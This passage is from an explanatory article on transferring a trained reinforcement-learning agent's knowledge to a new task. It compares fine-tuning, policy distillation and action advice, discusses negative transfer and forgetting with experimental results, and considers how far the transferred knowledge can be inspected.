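# Transferring a trained agent's knowledge to a new task: fine-tuning, policy distillation and action advice, and how far each can be inspected

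## What it means to move an agent's knowledge to a new task

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a maze on a grid. The environment returns a number that scores what just happened, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that the scores tend to rise. An agent that starts from random behaviour can need millions of steps to master one game, and Castagna (2025) observes in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change to the task often invalidates what the agent has learned. Transfer learning is the attempt to use what an agent learned on one task to speed up or improve learning on another. Psychologists had studied the same effect in people and animals for most of a century before computer scientists applied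 it to reinforcement learning. Taylor and Stone (2009) sketch this history in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, an early survey of the field.

### States, rewards, policies and values

At each time step *t* the agent receives a description of its situation, the state $s_t$, and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a reward $r_{t+1}$, which may be zero or negative. The agent's policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule that gives its probability of taking each action in each state. For instance, a policy might assign "move forward" a probability of 0.9 and "turn left" 0.1 in one square of a maze.

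Rewards often come late. Most squares of a maze pay nothing, yet some of them are much better places to be than others. The state-value function captures this. It is the total reward an agent can expect from a state onward if it keeps following its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+3} + \dots \;\big|\; s_t = s \,\big]$$

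The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over everything that might happen under the policy, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ now after 15 steps of discounting but only 0.84 after 17, so the shorter route has the higher value. $V$ depends on the task as well as on the policy, so moving a wall can sharply lower the value of a square even if the policy has not changed.

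Many current algorithms are actor-critic methods, which train two neural networks side by side (or one network with two outputs). A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes. The actor is the policy: it takes in a state and outputs action probabilities. The critic takes in a state and outputs an estimate of $V$. After each action, the algorithm compares the critic's earlier estimate with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It makes the action more probable if this sum is higher than the earlier estimate, and less probable if it is lower. It also moves the critic's estimate towards the sum, so value spreads backwards from states that give reward to the states that lead to them. After training, the agent needs only the actor.

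### Teachers, students and what passes between them

The source task is the one the first agent trained on, and the target task is the new one. The first agent is the teacher, and the agent learning the target task is the student.

The two tasks may differ in almost any respect. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a standard simulated two-legged runner. A second version of its task might change the positions it can occupy, the force its joints can apply, the reward, the physics, the starting posture or the length of a run. Castagna distinguishes transfer between agents on the same task, where the teacher's knowledge applies unchanged, from transfer between tasks, where some of it may not apply. Transfer between tasks is harder, and researchers usually keep it manageable by holding something fixed. In *CADENT* (Alinejad,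 Wang and Atia, 2026), for example, both tasks have the same actions, while states, dynamics and rewards may vary.

The three methods differ in what they hand over:

- Fine-tuning hands over weights: the student starts with some or all of the teacher's network and continues training on the target task.
- Policy distillation hands over action probabilities: training pulls the student's $\pi(a|s)$ towards the teacher's.
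- Action advice hands over suggested actions: in some states during the student's training the teacher picks the move, and the student carries it out and learns from the result.

Copied weights work only in a network, or part of one, with the same layout. Probabilities and actions refer to the task itself, so a student with a very different network can still use them.

### Measuring whether the teacher helped

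The usual yardstick is a second student, identical except that it trains on the target task from scratch. Suppose both students train for 500,000 steps, with these invented results:

| Measure | From scratch | With a teacher | Effect of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward at the start | 0.05 | 0.20 | initial gain of 0.15 |
| Steps needed to reach 0.50 | 400,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 fewer |
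| Average reward at the end | 0.60 | 0.75 | final gain of 0.15, or 25% |

Taylor and Stone call the initial gain the "jumpstart" and the second measure "time to threshold". They add the total reward over all of training, and they criticize all the measures. The jumpstart describes the student only before it has learned anything. The threshold is arbitrary. Final performance assumes that learning has finished, which can be hard to tell or impractical to wait for, so in practice it is often the performance when the experimenters stopped training.

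Percentages can also mislead. If every episode earned a bonus of 1, whatever the agent did, the final scores above would become 1.60 and 1.75. The student would have learned exactly as much as before, but the improvement would shrink from 25% to about 9%. Taylor and Stone make this point about ratios of total reward, but it holds for any percentage change, which is a good reason not to compare percentages across games that keep score differently.

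The teacher's own training also takes steps. If it took 200,000, the student with a teacher reached 0.50 after 450,000 steps in all, and starting from scratch would have been quicker. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls the comparison "weak transfer" when it leaves out the source training and "strong transfer" when it includes it. Leaving it out is fair if the teacher already exists for other reasons, which is the situation that makes transfer attractive.

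### When the teacher does harm

Negative transfer occurs when a student with a teacher ends up worse than one trained from scratch. (Castagna's wider definition also includes a student that is only delayed.) The effect is real and sometimes large. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) reports Atari experiments with DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action. Trained from scratch on Pong, the agent averaged 11.78 over its last 200 episodes. With pre-training on Space Invaders, it averaged half that, 5.89. With pre-training on Breakout, it averaged 12.69, a small rise that lies within the spread between runs. The result of transfer therefore depends on the pair of games, not on the target game alone.

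One possible cause in such cases is over-fitting to the source task, where the teacher relies on features or habits that work only there. This differs slightly from the usual sense of over-fitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones of the same kind. A teacher can play every new episode of its own task perfectly, with habits that may be the best possible for that task, and still be over-fitted for the purposes of transfer.

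Some theory supports this worry, though it is not specific to reinforcement learning. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) analyses how to train a source model when the only aim is to do well on the target task afterwards. In the ordinary case, where the two tasks are related but imperfectly aligned, the source model that transfers best is regularised more strongly (held closer to something simple) than the one that performs best on the source task.

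### A locked door

*Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning* (Campbell, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example set in a gridworld, a maze of squares, with four connected rooms. In the source task there are no doors, and the agent can walk through any opening to reach a goal square. In the target task exactly one locked door separates the agent from the goal, and the agent has to pick up a key and unlock it. The agent, goal and key start in new random positions each episode. In the main version, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal.

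That last detail makes the target task much harder than it looks. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) lists the controls in MiniGrid, a widely used package of similar worlds: turning left or right, moving forward, picking up, dropping, toggling (which opens a door) and a "done" action. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the package's own key-and-door task, in which the agent earns nothing for taking the key or unlocking the door. An untrained agent has to complete the whole sequence by chance, in order, before it receives any sign that the key was useful.

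A teacher trained in the world without doors can teach the student a lot, because the movement controls are the same in both tasks, and so are the skills of recognising the goal and finding a way from room to room. Once the student is through the door, the rest of the target task is the same as the source task.

Before the student has the key, however, the teacher's habit of heading straight for the goal leads only to the locked door. In one episode that Campbell and colleagues illustrate, the teacher's first suggestions point towards the door while the key is still on the floor, and its suggestions become useful again once the student has reached the rooms beyond. The teacher has neither good nor bad advice about fetching a key, because its training never involved one.

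The value function shows how large the error is. In the source task, suppose the teacher starts from a square where its goal reward of 1 is discounted over 15 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Campbell and colleagues also used, that square is worth 0.86. If a locked door then blocks the route and the key is left where it is, an agent following the same policy walks to the door and stays there, and the square's value falls to nearly zero.

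The teacher's moves can't be sorted into good and bad, because the same move can be either, depending on the student's situation. "Head for the doorway" is bad advice before the student has the key and good advice afterward. How much damage the habit does also depends on the layout. Campbell and colleagues built a second version in which the agent starts in the bottom rooms and has to reach the top ones, so that more of the teacher's advice is unhelpful. The three methods perform very differently in the two versions.

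### What was sent, and what the student owes to it

An inspector may want to know what knowledge transferred from the teacher, perhaps to check that no bad habit came with the useful skills. The inspector then has two separate things to find out.

One thing an engineer can store and inspect is the transfer record, meaning what was sent. Depending on the method, this is the copied weights, the target probabilities, or the list of states and suggested actions. These records differ greatly in how readable they are. A file of weights is complete, but a person can't tell what it means by looking at it, whereas "in this square, the teacher said go forward" needs no decoding. Campbell and colleagues present this readability as an advantage of action advice, because an observer can "see precisely what information has been exchanged".

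The other is uptake, the part of the student's final behaviour that the teacher caused. Identifying it requires knowing how the student would have behaved with a different teacher, or with none, and even a perfect record may not show that.

Suppose the student has finished training in the locked-door world, and it now fetches the key, opens the door and walks to the goal. The inspector has a list of every suggestion the teacher made during training, including many to walk towards the goal in the last room. The student does walk towards it, but a student trained from scratch for long enough would too. The advice may have saved time without otherwise changing the finished policy.

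The list also contains suggestions to walk to the locked door without the key. The student followed some of them early on and earned no reward, so training made those moves less likely. The finished student shows no trace of these suggestions, although they are still in the record.

The key is the most awkward case because no suggestion on the list mentions it, yet the teacher's advice about the far side of the door may well be why the student learned to fetch the key in the time available. An inspector who relied on the list alone would conclude that the student learned this without help. Early in training, the student opens the door only by luck, and without help it would usually wander on the far side until time ran out. With a teacher to guide it from there, nearly every lucky opening ends in a reward. The critic's estimates rise first for the squares beyond the door, then for standing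 at the door with the key, then for the square where the key lies, and the actor's probabilities follow.

To measure uptake, one has to train a second student without the teacher, or without some part of what the teacher sent, and compare how the two behave. The percentage change against training from scratch is a crude version of this comparison. It gives the total effect on the score but doesn't show which behaviour the effect came from, and a change of zero can mean that the teacher did nothing or that its help and its harm cancelled out. A more detailed measurement needs more training runs. Training is noisy enough that Campbell and colleagues ran each method in the gridworld ten times from different random starts, and an inspector who wanted to know what a single group of suggestions had contributed would have to repeat a similar set of runs without that group.

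## Fine-tuning: copying the weights and training on

Fine-tuning starts the student from the teacher's weights. It needs no special algorithm or network design, and Campbell and colleagues attribute its popularity to this simplicity.

An engineer still has to decide how much to copy. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The layers nearest the input turn raw observations into features (in a maze, perhaps "wall ahead"), and the last layers turn features into action probabilities. Campbell and colleagues compared three versions:

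- Copy every layer and let training change all of them.
- Copy only the input layers, give the rest random starting weights, and train everything.
- Copy only the input layers and freeze them, so that training changes only the new layers.

A student that starts with a copy of all the teacher's layers initially behaves exactly like the teacher. If it copies only the input layers, it initially acts at random but already has features to learn from.

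The two networks must have the same layout because each weight multiplies the output of a particular unit in the layer below, and a network of a different shape may not have that unit. Even a change in what the agent observes causes a mismatch at the first layer. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, had this problem when they moved the policy of a simulated robot hand from turning objects to inserting pegs, which added ten inputs and made nine old ones obsolete. Adding the new inputs to the old network worked in four out of five runs and took about 35 hours of training. A new network that first learned to imitate the old one succeeded in all five runs and took about 20 hours.

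Copying the weights also transfers unhelpful habits along with useful skills. In the locked-door example, the habit of heading for the doorway and the skill of steering round walls are stored in the same set of weights, and nobody knows which weights hold which. Campbell and colleagues point out that practitioners don't know which parts of the teacher's knowledge will be useful or which layers contain them, so they try different subsets of layers until the score is good enough.

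Two teachers that play equally well can pass on different representations. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* compares DQN with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm, on a maze that both solved. The DQN network represented states similarly when their positions in the maze were equivalent, whereas the PPO network did so when the states called for the same action. In the Atari games tested, the DQN networks transferred better.

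### Skills lost before the agent needs them

Fine-tuning copies everything the trained agent has learned, but further training often begins by destroying useful skills, as Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) show in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*.

They divide the states of the target task into two groups. CLOSE states are easy to reach from the start, so the agent visits them constantly. FAR states lie beyond them, so the agent sees them only after it has learned to get through the CLOSE states. In the locked-door world, the rooms on the agent's side of the door are CLOSE and the rooms beyond it are FAR.

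Early in fine-tuning, nearly all the student's experience comes from CLOSE. The network uses the same weights for all states, so each update for a CLOSE state also changes behaviour in FAR, and the student gets no experience there to correct the change. By the time the student reaches FAR, it may no longer perform well. Wołczyk and colleagues call this forgetting of pre-trained capabilities. Ordinary supervised learning largely avoids the problem because it shuffles its examples, so every kind appears throughout training.

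The problem takes two common forms. In a state coverage gap, the teacher performs well in FAR but never learned CLOSE. A robot arm might be able to pick up an object but now have to open a drawer first. In an imperfect cloning gap, the teacher is a slightly faulty copy of a good agent. It is decent everywhere, but its small errors add up, so it rarely reaches FAR. Training then corrects the errors in CLOSE but makes the agent worse in FAR. This form is likely when the teacher learned by imitating recorded play, or when the reward has changed a little.

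### A network with two weights

One of Wołczyk and colleagues' toy tasks is small enough to follow by hand. An agent starts at home, at one end of a line, walks right to fetch an apple and then walks left to bring it back. Its only observation is a number $o$, equal to $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back. Its network has two weights, $w$ and $b$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot o + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

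The teacher has practised only the way back, where the right move is left. Each update changes $b$ by some amount and $w$ by $o$ times that amount. The numbers below are invented, but they follow this rule with $c = 0.5$:

| | $w$ | $b$ | Goes right on the way out | Goes left on the way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −1.2 | −2.4 | 14% | 95% |
| After training on the way out | −3.2 | 1.6 | 96% | 50% |

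The student has learned to reach the apple, but once there it has only about a 50% chance of turning for home. The cause is $b$, which pushes the agent in the same direction whatever it observes. The teacher relied on $b$ to go left, so training the student to go right on the way out had to reverse $b$.

If $c$ is 2 instead, the two observations are easier to tell apart and the teacher relies mostly on $w$. The same procedure changes the weights from −1.2 and −0.6 to −1.76 and −0.32, and the chance of going left on the way back rises from 95% to 98%. So sharing weights can help or harm, depending on how the teacher solved its own task. In Wołczyk and colleagues' runs, forgetting was worse when $c$ was small and when the apple was further away, since a longer walk delays the agent's first practice of the return.

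### Penalties that protect the old skills

The remedies come from continual learning, the study of how to train one network on a series of tasks. Most of them penalize the student during training for departing from the teacher.

Elastic weight consolidation puts the price on the weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta^*_i - \theta_i)^2$$

Here $\theta^*_i$ is a copied weight, $\theta_i$ is its current value, and $F_i$ (from the Fisher information) measures how strongly the teacher's action probabilities respond to a small change in that weight. Changing a weight that matters more to the old skill therefore adds a larger penalty. In the toy task with $c = 0.5$, $F$ is four times as large for $b$ as for $w$. The values that reach 96% on the way out with the smallest penalty are then $w = -6.2$ and $b = 0.1$, which keep the 95% on the way back. The protection is much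 less exact in a deep network, where weights interact but the formula still treats each one separately.

The behavioural-cloning penalty puts the price on behaviour instead. Before fine-tuning, the engineer stores a set $\mathcal{B}$ of states from the source task, with the teacher's action probabilities in each. The student then pays for disagreeing with them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_*(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s))\big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

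The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are equal. In the toy task, the unprotected student's coin flip on the way back would incur a penalty of about 0.5. In effect, the penalty makes the student constantly rehearse states that it can't yet reach.

Kickstarting, covered in the next section, applies the same divergence to the states the student is currently visiting. A fourth method, episodic memory, keeps some of the teacher's old experience in the student's training data, so it suits only algorithms that learn from stored experience.

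### Two games and a robot arm

Wołczyk and colleagues tested these methods on three much larger tasks. NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every play. The teacher was an existing network that had learned by imitating 115 billion moves of AutoAscend, a rule-based program. Unlike AutoAscend, it rarely left the first level, so this was an imperfect cloning gap with the first level as CLOSE. The results below are average scores, over 1,000 games per run for all but the teacher:

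| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Teacher, without further training | 5,218 |
| From scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning lost nearly nine-tenths of the teacher's score and ended slightly below an agent trained from scratch. The best retention method doubled the teacher's score, a record for a neural network on this version of the game. Wołczyk and colleagues also switched off a bonus for varied actions in the retention runs, which may explain part of the difference. But tests on single levels also point to forgetting. Among agents started from saved games on the fourth level, those trained with kickstarting or behavioural cloning consistently did better than the plainly fine-tuned one.

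In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of linked rooms with very rare rewards, there was a state coverage gap because the teacher had practised only from Room 7 onward, while the student had to play from the first room. During plain fine-tuning, the student's success in Room 7 fell before it reached that room. Success began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the student arrived there, but never returned to the teacher's level. Behavioural cloning and elastic weight consolidation both kept success in Room 7 steady, though elastic weight consolidation levelled off at a lower overall score.

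The robot task has four stages that a simulated arm must finish in a single episode: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. The teacher had mastered the last two. With behavioural cloning, the student completed all four stages about 80% of the time. Plain fine-tuning performed practically the same as training from scratch, over at least 20 runs of each.

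The choice of penalty depends on where the teacher acts well. Kickstarting worked best in NetHack because the teacher was decent on the first level too, so staying close to it there did little harm. Kickstarting failed completely in the other two tasks because the teacher had never seen the CLOSE states, and the penalty held the student to the teacher's arbitrary action probabilities in them. Behavioural cloning leaves the student free in CLOSE and keeps training it to imitate the teacher in FAR. Even in NetHack, it did better on one set of puzzle levels deep in the dungeon, which the kickstarted student began to forget because it didn't visit them early on.

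Behavioural cloning needs states from the source task, although on the robot, 100 stored states were enough to keep performance good after a larger initial drop. Elastic weight consolidation and kickstarting need only the teacher's weights. Elastic weight consolidation beat plain fine-tuning in all three main tests but consistently did worse than other methods. Every penalty preserves the teacher's mistakes along with its skills, which is a serious drawback if the teacher has over-fitted.

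### A relearned skill is a different skill

In the robot experiments, Wołczyk and colleagues also recorded the teacher's moves on the final stage and tracked the probability the student assigned to them during plain fine-tuning. After 100,000 steps, the student still gave some of these moves a high probability, but its success rate on that stage had already fallen to zero. After 500,000 steps, the probabilities had collapsed for all of the moves. The student later relearned the stage, but the probabilities never returned to their old level, so it had learned a different way to complete it.

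Measurements inside the network are consistent with this. Activity in the policy's early layers moved away from the teacher's and then partly returned, while activity in its later layers did not. The student had lost the skill needed for the last stage and learned it again, at about the speed of a student that never had a teacher. An inspector who knew that the student started from the teacher's weights, and saw that both could do the last stage, would naturally but wrongly assume that the skill came from the teacher.

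With plain fine-tuning, the student forgets more when it has to get through more new stages before reaching the ones it already knows. Wołczyk and colleagues measured how much faster the student learned two old stages than a student trained from scratch, on a scale where 0 means no faster and 1 is the maximum. With one new stage before the old ones, plain fine-tuning scored 0.18 and 0.28. With four, it scored 0.00 and 0.03, while behavioural cloning stayed above 0.9 throughout. When the old stages came first, the student forgot nothing, and plain fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods or slightly better. Larger networks did not clearly reduce forgetting.

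### When the first updates do the damage

The student can also forget skills that it uses from the start. Lee and colleagues began peg insertion at a stage that their robot-hand policy could already handle, but direct fine-tuning reduced its success rate to 0% within a few updates.

They blame the critic. It had learned to predict rewards for turning objects, and its estimates were wrong for inserting pegs. The actor followed these bad estimates in large steps, its behaviour changed, and the next batch of experience came from a policy that was already worse. Their remedy had three parts: a new actor that first imitates the old one, a period in which only the critic learns, and a learning rate (the size of each update) that starts low. They tested the parts with five runs per variant:

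| Variant | Runs that reached full difficulty | Success rate in training |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 5 of 5 | 46% |
| Without the critic's head start | 4 of 5 | 28% |
| Only the low learning rate | 0 of 5 | 27% |
| Imitation and head start, but a high learning rate | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| Direct fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The last row shows a limit to Wołczyk and colleagues' advice to use retention methods routinely. Penalizing the student for departing from the teacher did not prevent failure when the learning rate was a hundred times too high, and in one further test the penalty made training fail even at the low rate. Wołczyk and colleagues trained the NetHack critic for 500 million steps before fine-tuning the policy, so they never tested their penalties with an untrained critic.

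In other systems, the KL penalty seems essential. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Video PreTraining, a Minecraft agent that first learned from videos of people playing. When its developers removed the penalty from fine-tuning, training collapsed after some early progress.

Another option is to leave the copied weights unchanged and train small added modules, a technique called LoRA. The evidence conflicts on how well this preserves old abilities. *Leveraging Offline Supervision* reports that it preserves them well in robot models built on language models. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites language-model results in which LoRA sometimes degraded old abilities about as much as full fine-tuning did. The old behaviour can change even when the old weights are frozen, because the added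 modules change what the whole network does.

### RL's Razor

Language-model researchers usually use "forgetting" differently, to mean that a model gets worse at its earlier tasks, whether or not the new task needs them. Reinforcement learning seems to cause much less of this forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers from elsewhere. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method so that they could compare models that were equally good at the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task at the expense of the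 old ones.

They then looked for a quantity that predicts the loss. The best was the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over inputs $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x))\big]$$

To study this closely, they used a small image classifier that had to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this toy task and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the toy task, so for someone inspecting a fine-tuned network, the size of its weight changes is a less reliable guide to forgetting than the divergence.

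The toy task also shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, where "4" and "8" both count as correct, the starting model answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with 0.2 and "7" with 0.2. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own correct answers, so it removes "7" and leaves "4" at roughly 0.75 and "8" at 0.25. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all say "8" produces a model that always answers "8". Both models are now always right, but the divergence from the starting model is 0.22 for reinforcement learning and 1.61 for supervised fine-tuning, averaging this time over the new model's probabilities, as Shenfeld and colleagues do in their proof. They prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning finds the correct policy closest to the starting model, and they call this tendency RL's Razor.

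The best evidence that closeness to the starting model affects forgetting more than the algorithm does comes from a further experiment, in which researchers calculated which correct labels lay closest to that model and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

Later researchers also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but they dispute the law. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles. Supervised fine-tuning gained 25.5 percentage points on the puzzles but lost an average of 36.4 points on other tasks. Reinforcement learning gained 60.4 points on the puzzles and lost none on the other tasks. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they attribute the advantage to training on the model's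 own current answers. They found that supervised fine-tuning kept most of this advantage when it used answers the model generated afresh at the start of each pass through the data.

However, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 in their experiments, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another. Each comparison included only six models.

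A theorem in *TMS* (2026) may explain why the law is unreliable. The change in a model's score on an old task can't exceed the average of $\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$, provided the divergence is measured on prompts from that task. Shenfeld and colleagues measure it on the new task, because nobody can list everything a large model could do before fine-tuning. Their measurement is therefore a proxy that works only as long as behaviour on old and new prompts changes together.

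*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account of what goes wrong in supervised fine-tuning. It analyses a simple classifier whose teacher is always correct but prefers certain wordings. It proves that learning these preferences alone can cause errors on a task the classifier had mastered, whereas reinforcement learning from the same start keeps perfect accuracy. Old examples can counteract the loss. In the model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on new data alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero, and mixing in a fraction $\lambda$ of old examples preserves a share of exactly $\lambda$.

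Plain reinforcement learning probably destroyed the teacher's skills in the games because the new task was further from what the teacher could already do than it was for the language models. The language models could already do some of the new task, and training only had to make their better answers more likely. The game-playing students had to learn parts of the task that their teachers had never seen or handled poorly. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting once the new target was far enough from the starting policy. Language models can forget too. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) cites forgetting scores between 6.4% and 56.1% for abilities that models gained and then lost during training on mathematics, under both kinds of fine-tuning.

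### Networks that stop learning

A copied network can also have the opposite problem of keeping its old behavior and learning too little. *AltNet* (2025) defines loss of plasticity as the gradual decline of an agent's ability to adapt to new information, and notes that its precise cause is still unknown. A fine-tuned network inherits this loss with the copied weights, while a student that starts from random weights does not have it.

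*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes the effect in language models. After too much supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning produced large gradients (the values that determine which way each weight moves) but little useful change in the weights and little improvement. Blending the weights with those of the original model helped, as did resetting the neurons most responsible for abnormal outputs.

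Stopping the teacher's training early may not prevent plasticity loss. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) found that the loss was most pronounced early in training on three simulated control tasks. Noise made it worse in harder tasks and sometimes limited it in easier ones. Each agent learned a single task, so the results are only indirect evidence about transfer.

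Retention methods can add to the difficulty, since penalising changes to the weights also limits what the student can learn. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect this is why elastic weight consolidation tended to fail in their smallest robot networks, which had two layers. Resetting the whole network restores its ability to learn, but performance drops sharply each time. *AltNet* describes one proposal that avoids copying weights by training a freshly initialised network to reproduce the old policy and continuing from there.

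## Policy distillation: matching the teacher's action probabilities

Policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher's action probabilities, so the student can be a network of any size or design, or even a decision tree. The engineer has to run the teacher during training or store its outputs in advance.

Engineers first used distillation in supervised learning to compress large classifiers into small ones. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) extended it to reinforcement learning in *Policy Distillation*.

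### The loss and its temperature

Write $\pi_T$ for the teacher's policy and $\pi_\theta$ for the student's, where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. In its basic form, distillation takes a set of states $\mathcal{D}$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s))\big]$$

The behavioural-cloning penalty in fine-tuning has the same form, but it protects skills the student already has, while distillation has to teach the student those skills. Many papers instead use the cross-entropy $H(\pi_T, \pi_\theta) = -\sum_a \pi_T(a|s)\log \pi_\theta(a|s)$. It equals the divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so in any given state it trains the student in the same way.

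Rusu and colleagues' teachers were DQN agents that played Atari games. A DQN agent has no action probabilities. It outputs a Q-value for each action, which is the discounted reward it expects if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. A softmax function turns these values into probabilities:

$$\pi_T(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the probabilities favor the top choice. Classifiers usually give their first choice nearly all the probability, so engineers raise the temperature to give more to the second and third. Q-values need a lower temperature because they are often close together, as a single joystick move rarely changes the expected total reward by much. Suppose three actions are worth 5.00, 4.98 and 4.90. With $\tau = 1$, their probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. With $\tau = 0.01$,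 the setting that worked best for Rusu and colleagues, they are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00004.

*Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) explains that when the teacher's action probabilities are nearly flat, small copying errors can change which action is most probable. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) still uses the same loss and cites the advice to keep the temperature low. An actor-critic teacher already outputs probabilities, so its outputs need no conversion.

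The same example shows why probabilities are more informative than the chosen action. The first two actions are almost tied, and their order may be an accident of the teacher's training. A student that learns only from the chosen action is taught that the second-best action is as wrong as the worst one. Copying the Q-values avoids this, but a squared error gives almost no weight to the 0.02 gap that determines which action is chosen.

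Rusu and colleagues compared all three targets, using students with the same network as the teacher. They started the test games from positions that human experts had reached, so that a memorised sequence of moves would not help. The numbers are percentages of the teacher's score:

| Game | Best action only | Q-values | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 77.6 | 33.9 | 94.7 |
| Freeway | 101.4 | 99.4 | 103.5 |
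| Pong | 94.9 | 94.4 | 100.9 |
| Q*bert | 147.6 | 122.2 | 155.0 |

Across ten games, students with a quarter of the teacher's weights beat their teachers on average, and students with 7% of the weights equalled them. A single larger network that learned from all ten teachers reached 89% of their scores on average, ranging from 32% on Space Invaders to 155% on Seaquest. In all these tests the student played the game its teacher had trained on, so they measure how well distillation copies behaviour, not how useful the copy is in a new task.

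### Whose states the student learns from

Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, found dozens of versions of policy distillation in use and traced their differences mainly to three choices: which agent's play supplies the states, which divergence the loss uses, and whether the student also learns from the task's reward.

Rusu and colleagues trained the student on states from the teacher's play. A good teacher makes few mistakes, so it visits only a small part of the possible states. An imperfect copy will sooner or later reach a state it was not trained on. If the states come from the student's play instead, the teacher can supply its action probabilities for any state the student reaches.

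Czarnecki and colleagues compared students that learned from the states they visited themselves with students that learned from the states the teacher visited, using 1,000 random gridworlds of 20 by 20 squares. The self-driven students recovered the teacher's full performance in about a third of the steps that the teacher-driven students needed. This advantage shrank when the teacher acted more randomly. The teacher-driven students were better only at matching the teacher in the states the teacher visits. The students were tables with separate entries for each observation, and Czarnecki and colleagues leave open how far the results apply to deep networks.

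The choice matters even more when the task has changed. In the locked-door world, the teacher never gets past the door when it plays, so its play contains no states from the far rooms. A student that gets through by chance can receive the teacher's probabilities in those rooms, but it also receives the teacher's unhelpful probabilities on the near side of the door.

### Why the updates can go round in circles

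Learning from the student's own states has a mathematical flaw. The natural loss is the average disagreement $\ell$ over the states the student visits:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\ell(s, \theta)\big]$$

Here, the student's weights determine both how much it disagrees with the teacher in each state and how often it visits that state. The usual update accounts only for the disagreement and treats the visited states as given. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, outside a special case, this update is not the gradient of any function, so the student is not doing gradient descent on any loss.

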